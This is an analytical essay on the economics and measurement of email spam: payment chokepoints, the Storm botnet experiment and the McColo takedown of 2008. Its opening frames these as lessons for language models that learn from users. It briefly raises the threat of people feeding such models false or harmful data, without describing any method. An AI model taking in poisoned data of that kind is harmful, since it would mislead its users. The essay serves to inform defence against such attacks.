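# Payment chokepoints and takedowns against email spam, and what they imply for language models that keep learning

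## How email spam made money, and how its decline is measured

Email spam is unsolicited bulk email, mostly advertising or fraud. In 2009, security companies that filter business email classified about 90% of messages as spam. In June 2015, Symantec, one of the largest of these companies, reported that the share had fallen to just under 50%, the first time it had been below half in over a decade.

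A common explanation credits most of the decline in spam to measures other than filtering. Police and technology companies carried out takedowns, which cut operators off from their botnets, networks of infected computers that one operator controls through command servers. Mail providers introduced sender authentication, technical checks that a message has the authority of the domain it claims to come from. Brand owners and card networks put pressure on the banks that took card payments for the spammers' shops. Filters, the programs that sort incoming messages into spam and not spam, also improved, but on this account they could not have caused the decline alone. Kirk's 2015 press article, *Spam rate falls below 50 percent for first time in a decade*, gives a somewhat different list of causes, which omits payment: quicker action by network providers, botnet shutdowns by law enforcement and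 Microsoft, and better filtering.

The explanation also matters for language models that keep learning from their users after release, because some people will try to teach them something false or harmful. Developers can train a model to resist bad data, which is roughly what the makers of spam filters do. Or they can control who gets an account, which sources the model learns from and who gets paid, which is closer to what the botnet hunters and the banks did. How far the spam record supports the second approach depends on what spammers needed to earn money and which measure of spam fell.

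### One email, one sale

Around 2000, a spammer might still have run the whole business alone, from sending the mail to shipping the goods. By 2010, different specialists handled different parts of it. The most complete study of this system is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the delivered goods. They collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, used software to visit the sites behind them, identified the business running each shop, and placed over 100 orders.

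On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet delivered an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site". It contained a picture of pills with prices, and clicking the picture opened a link. Spammers at the time often rented botnets from their operators. They needed botnets because mail servers used blocklists, which are shared lists of sender addresses whose mail a server refuses without reading it. A spammer using a few machines of his own would soon have them all blocked, whereas a botnet sends from a great many addresses.

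The link led to a domain name registered nine days earlier through the Russian registrar REGRU. A name server in China translated the name into the network address of a machine in Brazil. From there the browser loaded a shop called Pharmacy Express, a brand of Mailien, an affiliate programme in Russia. An affiliate programme runs the shop, the payments and the shipping, and pays spammers a commission on the sales they bring, typically 30 to 50%. The spammers have to cover the cost of the mailing out of that commission.

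At the checkout, the shop sent the buyer to a payment page on another domain, this time at an address in Turkey. The buyer entered card and shipping details there and received an order number, followed by a confirmation email with a tracking number and a contact for questions. The buyer's bank then sent the money through the card network to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Azerigazbank was the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. Ten days later the pills arrived from PPW, a supplier in Chennai, India.

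Shops advertised by spam shipped real goods partly to keep their merchant accounts, the accounts at acquiring banks through which they received card payments. If a shop took the money and sent nothing, customers would ask their banks to reverse the charges, and too many reversals would endanger the shop's standing with its payment providers. The shop would also lose repeat customers.

Levchenko and colleagues divide the chain into advertising, "click support" (the domains, name servers, web servers and shop software) and realization, meaning payment and delivery. Defenders had put nearly all their effort into the first two, and spammers had adapted. They turned to botnets in response to blocklists. When defenders began blocklisting the advertised domains too, spammers sent buyers through free hosting sites and link shorteners. When hosting companies shut down their servers, spammers paid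 extra for "bulletproof" hosts that ignore complaints. Domains were easy to replace. The researchers' copies of Grum produced 11.9 million links in three months using only 348 domains.

A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software that spam advertised. A chokepoint is a step that attackers must pass through and whose few suppliers are hard to replace. In 2010, bank payments were only a potential chokepoint. Card networks could already fine or expel a bank under their contracts, but the researchers concluded that whatever pressure the networks applied was not enough to stop the trade.

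### Volume, share and inbox

"Spam fell" can refer to any of three quantities. Spam volume is the number of spam messages sent or attempted, whether or not anyone receives them. Spam share is spam as a percentage of all email. Inbox spam is the spam that gets past every defence and reaches a reader. The daily figures below are invented, for a company whose mail server applies a blocklist and then a filter that catches nine out of ten of the spam messages that get past the blocklist.

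| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam volume | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| Wanted mail | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Spam share, counting everything | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Spam refused by the blocklist | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Spam caught by the filter | 90 | 135 | 135 |
| Inbox spam | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Spam share, counting after the blocklist | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Between the first year and the second, spam volume halves, but spam's share of all mail stays the same because wanted mail halves too. Readers get more spam than before because the senders have moved to addresses that the blocklist lacks. In the third year, wanted mail grows and nothing else changes, so the share drops to 50%.

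The first of these patterns has occurred in practice. Google (2010) reported that the volume of spam reaching its mail-filtering service fell 12% from the last quarter of 2009 to the first quarter of 2010, while spam's share of all messages held steady. Volume was still 6% higher than a year earlier, so whether it had risen or fallen depended on the starting point.

Email readers care most about the spam that reaches their inboxes, but this is also the quantity with the poorest data. It may not track total spam volume, because filters mostly react to outbreaks they have already seen, and a small campaign may never grow big enough for them to detect. Grooten (2015), in *Spam levels fall below 50% for the first time in 12 years*, suggested that spammers might therefore do better by sending less.

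### The long series

Most accounts of the decline compare June 2009 with June 2015. In June 2009, according to Kirk, 5.7 trillion of the 6.3 trillion messages sent were spam. In June 2015, 353 billion of 704 billion were. Taken at face value, these figures mean that spam volume fell to about a sixteenth of its earlier level in six years.

The later pair of figures can be partly traced. Symantec (2015) reported a spam share of 49.7% in its monthly intelligence report for June, down from 52.1% in April and 51.5% in May, and called it the lowest since September 2003. The report contains no message totals. *How reliable is Symantec's sub 50 spam level* (2015), by DMARC.org, an industry group for sender authentication, traced the totals to a VentureBeat article, which had apparently got them from Symantec. The totals give a spam share of 50.1% rather than 49.7%, a difference that rounding might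 explain.

Kirk's only cited source for the 2009 pair is "past data from Symantec", but the pair can be checked against figures that Symantec and its mail-filtering arm, MessageLabs, released nearer the time. InternetNews' *Botnet Blight* reported MessageLabs' estimate that the Cutwail botnet sent 75.1 billion messages a day in June 2009, or 45.8% of all spam, which implies a total of 164 billion a day. Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report* (2009) reproduced the press release with the average for the whole year, and Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008* gave the figure for July 2010.

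| Period | Spam per day | Spam share | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 190 billion (5.7 trillion a month) | 90% | Kirk |
| June 2009 | 164 billion (implied) | | InternetNews |
| 2009, average | 107 billion | 87.7% | Dark Reading |
| July 2010 | 230 billion | 90% | Scientific American |
| June 2015 | 11.8 billion (353 billion a month) | 50% | Kirk |

The 5.7 trillion figure is the right order of magnitude for June 2009, though on the high side. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting point. In one company's numbers, it is about ninefold from the 2009 average and nearly twentyfold from July 2010.

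Kirk's totals also imply that non-spam email fell from 600 billion messages in June 2009 to 351 billion in June 2015. Ordinary email is unlikely to have shrunk by two fifths. More likely, Symantec was counting a different pool of mail or scaling it up differently, in which case part of the sixteenfold fall in spam comes from the change in method.

The spam share is more reliable than the totals, and it can be converted into a volume by making an assumption about wanted mail. If *W* is the number of wanted messages and *s* the spam share, spam volume is *W* × *s* / (1 − *s*). A share of 90.4%, the MessageLabs figure for June 2009, means 9.4 spam messages for each wanted one; 49.7% means just under one. Spam volume therefore fell about ninefold if *W* stayed constant, or a little under fivefold if *W* doubled. Grooten, writing for the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, inferred only "at least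 a four-fold decrease" from the Symantec report. He did not show his working, but that is about the strongest conclusion the share supports.

Spam's share of email fell more slowly after 2015. The Russian security company Kaspersky measured it at 59.2% in the first quarter of that year. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing reports* give 44.99% for 2025, about 14 percentage points lower. The 2025 figure was down 2.28 points from 2024, with a peak of 52.87% in November.

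The Russian mailbox provider Mail handled 38 billion incoming messages in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, according to its press office (VerKo, 2026, *«Почта Mail» заблокировала 5 млрд спам-писем за три месяца*). Messages with spam or phishing fell by a third, and the company blocked about 5 billion. User complaints about spam, a rough measure of how much reaches inboxes, fell by only 20%. Mail attributed the drop in mass mailings to updated filters and machine-learning models. This is some evidence against the idea that filters are the minor cause, though a company that runs filters has an interest in the claim. Mail also saw attackers turn to more targeted messages.

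### Why the counts disagree

Other companies report very different shares for 2026. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) classes one in three of 3.1 billion messages from January as malicious or unwanted. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which compiles data from the network company Cloudflare, puts spam at 4.53% of scanned mail in the third quarter and malicious mail at 10.71%. With Kaspersky's 45% included, the companies' figures differ by about as much as Symantec's fell between 2009 and 2015.

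Measured spam rates depend partly on what counts as spam. Kaspersky (2026) includes scams, phishing and malware, while Cloudflare counts malicious mail separately. This choice can change whether spam appears to be rising or falling. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare's spam rate fell from 7.35%, while its rate of malicious mail doubled from 5.37%.

The companies also see different mail, because each counts what arrives for its own customers. Infopackets' *Symantec* noted in 2015 that people who buy filtering may be those with the worst spam problem. Cloudflare likewise counts only the messages it processes for its clients. Estimates of where spam comes from differ as a result. Kaspersky traced 32.50% of it to Russia in 2025 and 10.57% to the United States. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, found that 67.54% came from American addresses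 in Virus Bulletin's test in the third quarter of 2026, but warned that the figure holds only for their own samples.

The spam percentage also depends on whether a company counts mail before or after blocking. In the invented example above, the same first-year mail is 90% spam before the blocklist and 50% after it. In its May 2009 report, Symantec (2009) changed its method to include messages it blocked at the network level. MessageLabs, part of the same corporate group, used a different basis. Help Net Security's *June 2009 web security, spam, viruses and phishing highlights* (2009) reported its 90.4% for June as a ratio within traffic "from new and previously unknown bad sources", which appears to exclude senders MessageLabs already knew to be bad.

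Worldwide totals also rely on extrapolation, because no company sees all email and each scales up from the part it sees. MessageLabs stated Cutwail's output as 75,115,721,081 messages a day, though nobody could have measured it that precisely. Security companies also disagreed about which botnet was the biggest. Virus Bulletin's *Five botnets responsible for 75% of spam sent* (2009) reported figures from the security company Marshal8e6, which attributed 45% of spam to Rustock alone. That leaves 30% for the other four botnets combined, which is inconsistent with a 45.8% share for Cutwail.

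The sources conflict most sharply over whether spam declined at all. For June 2015, when Symantec reported 353 billion spam messages, DMARC.org found that Cisco was reporting 5.6 trillion and a spam share of roughly 86%, steady for the previous eighteen months. Cisco's total for 2015 is almost the same as Symantec's for 2009, so anyone comparing only those two figures would conclude that little had changed. A real decline is much more likely, given Kaspersky's spam share of 59.2% for early 2015 and the 54% year-on-year drop in volume that the security company Proofpoint reported in February 2015, but these figures do not settle its size.

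To judge a particular takedown or bank closure, it is therefore useful to compare figures within one company's series, over a short period, with the counting rule unchanged. Even then, recent figures can change. Cloudflare keeps classifying a month's mail after the month has ended, and its malicious share for June 2026 was initially 18.99% but had fallen to 9.73% when TechnologyChecker reran the same query in September.

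## What filters do to a spammer's income: the Storm botnet experiment of 2008

A spam filter reduces a spammer's sales by keeping messages from readers, but it cannot stop the spammer from sending them. Whether spam volume then falls depends on how much the spammer earns from each message and how much it costs to send.

Before 2008, there was little evidence of how much spammers earned. The best-known figure came from a 2003 newspaper story about a single spammer. Joshua Corman of IBM had claimed that the Storm botnet was making "millions and millions of dollars every day". In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) set out to measure the income directly. They reasoned that the only way to learn how many people buy from spam is to advertise a shop by spam and count the orders. Sending spam themselves would have been illegal and unethical, so they altered spam that Storm was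 about to send anyway.

### How the researchers redirected Storm's mail

Storm had three layers. The top layer was a few master servers, which the operators probably ran themselves. Infected computers that outside machines could reach became proxies, which relayed messages between the other two layers. The remaining infected computers were workers, which sent the spam. A worker requested a job from a proxy and received a message template, a list of email addresses and "dictionaries" (lists of words and links for filling in the template). It composed a different message for each address, tried to deliver them all and reported which deliveries had succeeded.

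The researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines with Storm and made them reachable from outside, so that they became proxies. Every job for a worker connected to one of these machines passed through the researchers' software, which replaced the links in the dictionaries with links to sites the researchers controlled. Over the experiment, 75,869 workers connected. These workers mailed the same people they would have otherwise, but anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised site.

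One copy was of an online pharmacy that mainly sold "male-enhancement" drugs. Visitors could browse and fill a shopping cart, but the checkout button produced an error page, so the researchers never collected a name or card number. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale and used the value of the cart as the sale amount. They could not tell whether the buyer would have completed the order or whether the card would have worked.

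The other copy was of a site that Storm used to infect new computers. Storm's emails promised an electronic postcard or an April Fool's joke and linked to the site, which offered a program to download. The researchers replaced that program with one that did nothing except report that someone had run it.

Many visits to such sites come from security companies' software rather than from people. The researchers therefore added an identifier to each pharmacy link and discarded visitors who arrived without one, who used several, or who loaded neither scripts nor images. About a tenth of the internet addresses that visited the pharmacy with a valid identifier belonged to automated visitors, which made 87% of all page requests but never reached the checkout.

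### From 347 million messages to 28 orders

The pharmacy campaign ran from 21 March to 15 April 2008, with Storm sending on 19 of the 26 days.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million (24%) | 21.1 million (25%) | 10.1 million (25%) |
| Reached an inbox | not measured | not measured | not measured |
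| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

About three quarters of the pharmacy messages failed before any filter scanned them, because the address did not exist or the receiving server refused the sender. The share that servers accepted is an estimate from the workers' delivery reports, some of which were lost when workers switched proxies or went offline.

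The empty row matters most for judging filters. The researchers could not say how many messages reached readers, because they did not know which filter, if any, protected each mailbox. They did, however, add the addresses of test accounts to the workers' lists. Gmail let 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, or about one in 14,600, and Yahoo let in 0.00173%. Hotmail let in none. A commercial Barracuda filter at the researchers' own department, on a slightly lenient setting, let in 0.131%. Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the services based on one campaign over a few weeks.

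The test accounts still give some idea of where the customers came from. If Gmail's filter had protected every mailbox on Storm's lists, about 23,700 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and the 10,522 visits would mean that nearly half of them led to a click. At Yahoo's rate, about 6,000 would have reached an inbox, fewer than the number of visits. Some people click on links in their spam folder, but most of the visitors probably had weaker filters or none. Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail together accounted for only about a sixth of the addresses that Storm targeted. The rest included many small mail domains that, judging by the delivery reports, had no effective protection.

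Response rates by country are further evidence of this. India, Pakistan and Bulgaria had the highest rates and the United States the lowest. Countries that responded more to the pharmacy emails generally also responded more to the fake postcards, so differences in demand for the pills probably don't explain the variation. The researchers suggested that it came from differences in filtering and in how much users knew about spam.

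### Scaling up to $7,000 a day

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, a little under $100 each, or about $105 a day over the 26 days. The researchers estimated from the number of workers connected to their proxies that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm. Dividing by 0.015 gives roughly $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or about $9,500 on the days when the campaign was active. If Storm had kept up the active rate all year, the pharmacy would have sold about $3.5 million in drugs, far below Corman's claim.

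This estimate is based on only 28 orders. The usual 95% range for a count of 28 rare events is about 19 to 40, so chance alone could put the income anywhere from about $4,700 to $10,000 a day. Any error in the 1.5% would add to that uncertainty. The estimate also leaves out repeat customers, which makes it too low, and counts every attempted order as completed, which makes it too high. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's web page, cautions that other campaigns, tactics and products may convert at quite different rates.

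### The profit equation

A spammer who works on commission for an affiliate programme makes

profit = *N* × *d* × *r* × *v* × *c* − (*N* × *k* + *F*)

where *N* is the number of messages sent, *d* the share that reach an inbox, *r* the share of those that lead to a sale, *v* the average value of a sale and *c* the commission. On the cost side, *k* is the cost of sending one more message and *F* covers whatever does not depend on volume, such as programmers, domains and hosting.

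A filter acts on *d*. The experiment could measure only the product of *d* and *r*, which was 28 sales from 347.6 million messages, or one in 12.4 million. With an average sale of $97.57, a million messages bring in $7.86. Lecture slides on the study, also called *Spamalytics*, put the commission at 40% for a seller working through the affiliate programme Glavmed. At that rate, the spammer earns $3.14 per million messages, before the cost of sending them.

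In 2008, the going price for having someone else send spam was a little under $80 per million messages, about a tenth of what legitimate bulk mailers charged. At that price, sending this campaign's 347.6 million messages would have cost over $25,000 and earned about $1,100 in commission. Kanich and colleagues calculated that even with a 50% commission, the price would have had to be 20 times lower before buying delivery made sense.

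Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The researchers thought this was because its operators were advertising for themselves and paid nobody for delivery. The pharmacy campaign and the campaigns that spread Storm went to almost the same mix of mail domains, and both used addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected computers. Storm's smaller campaigns went to a different mix of domains and did not use those addresses, and may have been paid work for outsiders. If the researchers were right, the operators' main expense was writing and maintaining the software, perhaps the wages of two or three good programmers, and sending an extra million messages cost them almost nothing.

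Levchenko and colleagues reported that by 2010 spammers often did rent botnets. Either the price had dropped a long way by then, or other campaigns earned much more per message than Storm's, or both.

### When a better filter means more spam

Suppose all the filters improve so that they let through a tenth of the share of spam they did before, and the spammer responds by sending ten times as many messages. *N* rises tenfold and *d* falls tenfold, so the total commission and the number of messages that reach readers stay the same, while the cost of sending grows. The table leaves out fixed costs and rounds the commission to $3 per million messages sent under the old filter, which makes it 30 cents under the new one.

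| Cost of sending a million messages | Old filter, 1 million sent | New filter, 1 million sent | New filter, 10 million sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| $0.10 | $2.90 | $0.20 | $2.00 |
| $0.30 | $2.70 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.00 | $2.00 | −$0.70 | −$7.00 |

If sending a million messages costs less than 30 cents, sending more is still profitable, but the spammer has to send far more to recover his old income. Above 30 cents, every additional message loses money, and he does best to stop. The same improvement in filtering can therefore multiply spam volume or end the campaign, depending on the cost of sending.

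The last column of the table is best read as an upper limit on how far a spammer can make up for a better filter by sending more mail. Under the old filter, each extra million messages would have earned him even more, so he was presumably already sending about as many as his botnet and address lists allowed. Storm mailed some addresses more than once, since its 347.6 million pharmacy messages went to only 213.8 million different addresses. Someone who has ignored two advertisements for Viagra is probably less likely to buy after a third, so ten times the mail would bring in less than ten times the sales.

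A spammer who cannot send more messages has to cover his fixed costs from a smaller income. Storm's estimated sales of $7,000 a day would bring in $2,800 in commission, or about $1 million a year. If filters missed a tenth as many messages, that would fall to about $100,000, which has to pay for the programmers, the domains and the bulletproof hosting. Hosting was hard to cut because, although most visits came within a day of the message, one in ten came between a week and a month later, and a shop that had vanished by then lost those sales. At $100,000 a year the business might well have closed. Kanich and colleagues thought that margins in this campaign might already be thin enough to make spammers vulnerable to new defences.

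### The case for filters

Filters do their main job even if spam volume doesn't fall, because a message that never reaches the inbox doesn't bother or defraud anyone. Google, the largest provider, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through, or roughly two a year for each of the 2.5 billion users Google reported a year later.

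The rate is Google's own, and a provider can count missed spam only if it finds out about it, for example when a user reports it. The figure is also old. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* shows that the company was already claiming an accuracy above 99.9% when 50 to 70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. In the 2008 experiment, Gmail kept 99.993% of Storm's pharmacy messages out of the test inboxes. However, a filter described as blocking "more than 99.9%" could improve a lot without Google having to change the claim, since going from 99.9% to 99.99% is the tenfold reduction in the worked example.

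Google (2023) gives figures for one of the improvements behind that slogan. It replaced the part of the Gmail spam classifier that turns text into numbers with a new one called RETVec, and reported a 38% better detection rate and 19.4% fewer false positives (wanted messages classified as spam). The drop in false positives is important because any filter can catch more spam by throwing away more real mail. The 38% improvement cannot describe Gmail's defences as a whole, because a detection rate of 99.9% cannot rise by 38%. The starting rate must have been 72% or lower. The figure presumably refers to one component, or to the difficult messages left over from earlier checks.

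Google's most recent gains with a stated comparison are from the end of 2024. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that a new large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware was blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports each day. In the first month of the holiday season, users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier, even though email traffic had surged. The 35% drop is the most useful of Google's numbers because it concerns what users saw. But the rules for bulk senders had also taken effect between the two holiday seasons, so the filter may not explain the whole drop.

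Google's later statements give rates or counts without a comparison. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the 99.9% figure, this time for phishing and malware, and doesn't mention spam. Ramírez's *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (October 2026) reports that Gmail blocks over 100 million phishing attempts a day. Google's undated product page, *Gmail*, reports that nearly 10 million spam emails are blocked every minute, which is about 14 billion a day.

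Counts like these are a poor measure of how good a filter is, because they rise whenever attackers send more. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* describes a holiday season in which Gmail blocked 10% more than usual because of a spike in spam and phishing. The counts do show that senders still target Gmail despite its accurate filtering. Gmail blocked 15 billion messages a day in 2023, more than the 11.8 billion a day that Symantec's totals imply for all the world's spam in June 2015. Google and Symantec were counting different things, so this is not evidence that spam rose, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that near-perfect filters make senders stop.

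A better argument for an effect on spam volume rests on how many mailboxes have strong filters, rather than on Gmail's accuracy. Storm's customers probably came mostly from poorly protected mailboxes, so a spammer's income depends on how many of those are left. If strong filters, which let through practically nothing, spread from 20% to 80% of mailboxes over some years as people and companies move to large providers, the poorly protected share falls from 80% to 20%. The spammer's commission then falls from $3 per million messages to 75 cents, even if no single filter improves. Wider use of strong filters could therefore have been reducing spammers' income for years while the figure for Gmail stayed the same.

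Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, even though the harm estimate covers only the United States. They added that the cost would be much higher without companies' investment in anti-spam technology, so on these estimates filters are worth paying for even if they deter no spammers.

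Rao and Reiley's estimate of $200 million is at least plausible given the Storm results. In 2008 the security company IronPort estimated spam volume at over 120 billion messages a day. At $7.86 in sales per million messages, that would have brought in about $340 million a year. This comparison supports the estimate less than it seems to, because Rao and Reiley based their figure on studies in which researchers had infiltrated spammers' operations.

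### Pushing spammers into costlier methods

Defenders of filtering also point out that it made spamming harder. Content filters forced spammers to write software that makes every copy of a message different, as Storm's templates did. Blocklists had made botnets necessary, and the botnets needed constant replenishing. Of the 40,864 workers that sent the researchers delivery reports, 81% appeared at some point on the widely used Composite Blocking List. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive their first job, and the median time to listing for the rest was an hour and a half. Once workers were listed, most receiving domains accepted less of their mail.

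Storm's operators also used email to recruit replacement computers. About one in ten visitors to the fake postcard and April Fool sites downloaded and ran the program, and the researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day to the botnet. A filter that catches these messages reduces the operators' future sending capacity as well as their sales, and the profit equation leaves out the lost capacity.

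But costlier methods do not necessarily mean a higher cost per message. Building a botnet takes skill and time, which count toward *F*. Once it exists, the owners of the infected computers pay for the electricity and the connection, so *k* is close to zero. This is the top row of the table, where spammers respond to a better filter by sending more. Kanich and colleagues wrote that in the years before 2008, content filters had forced spammers to send even more spam, and that the contest between the two sides had changed how spammers worked without changing the spam problem much.

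Filters alone could thus easily explain a drop in inbox spam while volume stayed high or even grew. To explain a drop in volume, they must have cut spammers' income faster than spammers could make it up by sending more messages, which is more likely once botnets run short of new computers and address lists become less productive. This may have happened, and the statistical study of twelve takedowns discussed later attributes the start of the decline to filtering. It would have happened sooner if something else was also raising the cost of sending or shutting down botnets.

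## Disconnecting the hosting company McColo in 2008

McColo rented out servers in an office tower in San Jose, California, but was run from Moscow, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*. Its customers included botnet operators, fake pharmacies and distributors of child sexual abuse images. Spamhaus, which publishes some of the most widely used blocklists, had warned about McColo for several years without effect.

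Brian Krebs, a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months gathering evidence on McColo from security researchers. According to his blog, Security Fix (2008), he sent it on 10 November 2008 to the companies that supplied more than 90% of McColo's internet connection. Two of them, Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, withdrew their service the next day, and within hours the world's spam had fallen by about two thirds.

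No court or police force ordered the disconnection. Krebs (2008), in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, quoted a federal official who thought it would be hard to convince a jury that McColo was complicit. Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure said that his company had seen "no compelling overall picture" before the newspaper's report. The company checked blocklists for customers who sent spam, but McColo's command servers would not have appeared on them because infected computers elsewhere sent the messages. John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, doubted that either of McColo's internet providers had been unaware of the problem.

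### Why the infected computers fell silent

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) counts six major botnets that lost their command servers, including Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D. Hundreds of thousands of computers stopped sending spam that afternoon, although they were still infected.

Like Storm's workers, the infected computers had to fetch every job from a server. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) describes the same arrangement in Srizbi. Once the server was gone, the computers kept requesting work but received no reply. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reports that the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 machines doing this.

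Several of the programs also looked for their server at one fixed address. John, Moshchuk and colleagues ran captive copies of the main spam programs at the University of Washington and reported in *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* that Rustock and Srizbi contacted a fixed numerical address written into the program, and Mega-D a fixed domain name. Their copies of Rustock had used the same address for 164 days. An operator who plans a move can send out the new address through the old server, but McColo's customers lost the old server first. Srizbi had a backup method for finding a new server, but researchers kept it from working for about two weeks.

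Srizbi's owners had also put all their command servers, at least 25 of them, in McColo's building and on one block of addresses, which Stern calls a critical error. According to the security company Marshal8e6, Srizbi and two other botnets run from McColo, Mega-D and Rustock, had together been sending nearly 70% of the world's spam.

### A fall of 5%, or of 90%

Spamhaus noted that reports of the decline ranged from 5% to 90%. It expected some variation between mail providers, but not that much. Its own figure was about 60%, the University of Washington's was almost 60%, and Marshal8e6's was 70%. Spamhaus attributed the low figures to observers who counted spam only after a blocklist had refused most of it. Blocklists already stopped most botnet spam, so those observers had never seen the mail that disappeared.

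The invented figures below show how large this effect can be. In this example, the blocklist refuses nine out of ten messages from botnets and none of the other spam.

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet spam sent | 750 | 150 | 80% |
| Other spam sent | 250 | 250 | 0% |
| All spam sent | 1,000 | 400 | 60% |
| Botnet spam past the blocklist | 75 | 15 | 80% |
| All spam past the blocklist | 325 | 265 | 18% |

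Spamhaus advised anyone whose delivered spam had fallen by more than 30% to start using a blocklist. Spamhaus publishes blocklists, so it had an interest in giving this advice, but its arithmetic is correct.

Real differences between sites probably account for some of the range too. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified Srizbi's mail by a quirk in how its program opened network connections. Srizbi sent 30 to 45% of the spam arriving at a company in Tokyo in the spring and summer of 2008, but only 11 to 15% at the University of Wisconsin between February and April. Losing Srizbi would therefore have removed a much larger share of the company's spam than of the university's.

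### Which spam disappeared

Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, asked whether the lost spam had been hard or easy to block. He wrote in his slides that "we all cheer" if it was hard and "we all yawn" if it was easy. He studied the incoming mail of a British internet provider from 6 October to 24 November 2008. The provider had about 150,000 customers, including individuals and small and medium-sized businesses.

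The provider checked mail in stages. It first ran tests that needed little computing, such as checking whether the address existed and whether the sender was on a blocklist, and it chose which of these tests to apply for each customer. Mail that passed went to a commercial content filter, which needed more computing. Wanted mail stayed fairly steady throughout, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so a general drop in email cannot explain the results.

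Total spam fell sharply after the disconnection. It also varied much less from day to day, which suggests that a few large senders had been responsible for the earlier swings. Two of the cheap tests lost much of their usefulness:

- **Mail to non-existent addresses.** On some days before the disconnection, the provider rejected as many as 900,000 messages because nobody had the address. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day, a fall of 94% from the peak.
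- **Mail from senders on a blocklist.** This fell proportionately more than spam as a whole. The provider was adjusting the test during the study, so Clayton had usable figures only for the first half of November, which includes just a few days after the disconnection.

The lost spam therefore seems to have been disproportionately easy to block. A message to an address that doesn't exist bothers no one, and one from a blocklisted sender bothers only people whose provider doesn't use the list. If such messages made up much of the fall, email users benefited less than you would expect from the headline figure of 60% or more.

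Another of Clayton's figures weakens this conclusion. The provider applied each of the two tests to only a few of its customers. Across all customers, the lightweight tests together had stopped between 32% and 56% of spam before the disconnection, depending on the day, and they stopped about 43% afterwards, near the middle of that range, so the content filter's work must have fallen by roughly as much as total spam did. The paper's figures do not support the summary in Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009), which said the study found a much smaller reduction at the content filter. Clayton also had no count of the spam that got past every stage, so how much readers gained is unknown.

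Email users with weaker spam filters probably gained more from the disconnection. Adam O'Donnell of Cloudmark, which made the provider's content filter, told Krebs that people with very good filtering probably noticed nothing, while those with weaker filters likely saw a significant drop in spam. The Storm experiment suggested that most people who bought from spam had poorly protected mailboxes. The disconnection may therefore have eliminated a large part of the spammers' sales even though many email users saw no change.

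### The recovery

On Saturday 15 November, McColo bought a new connection to the European network Telia through a reseller. Its servers were still in the same building with the same network addresses, so infected computers could find them again at once. Spamhaus reported that Telia cut the connection within hours, but FireEye estimated that Rustock's operators might have had time to regain control of 10,000 to 15,000 of their roughly 100,000 computers. Rustock was sending spam again within days and lasted until 2011.

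The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) describes Srizbi's backup method. If an infected computer lost its server, it calculated a series of random-looking domain names, such as qpqduqud.com, and tried them until one worked. The operators could do the same calculation, register one of the names and point it at a new server. FireEye also worked out the method and bought the names first, but after about two weeks it decided it could no longer afford to keep buying them. The operators then registered names in Russia and set up servers in Estonia, which some 100,000 infected computers could reach for about 13 hours. They sent out a new template for Russian-speaking recipients, probably as a test, before the Estonian servers also went offline.

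This did not stop Srizbi permanently, and total spam was already rising. Martin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008) gave two estimates at the start of December, and the companies continued to disagree in later months. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, put the initial drop at 70% and the rise since November at 156%, which together imply that spam was at 77% of its old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam returned to its full old level in March.

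| Date | Spam volume compared with before the disconnection | Measured by | Carried by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2008 | less than half | IronPort | Martin |
| 1 December 2008 | about two thirds | MessageLabs | Martin |
| 26 January 2009 | 77% (implied) | Google | Google |
| Early February | 100% | IronPort | Stern |
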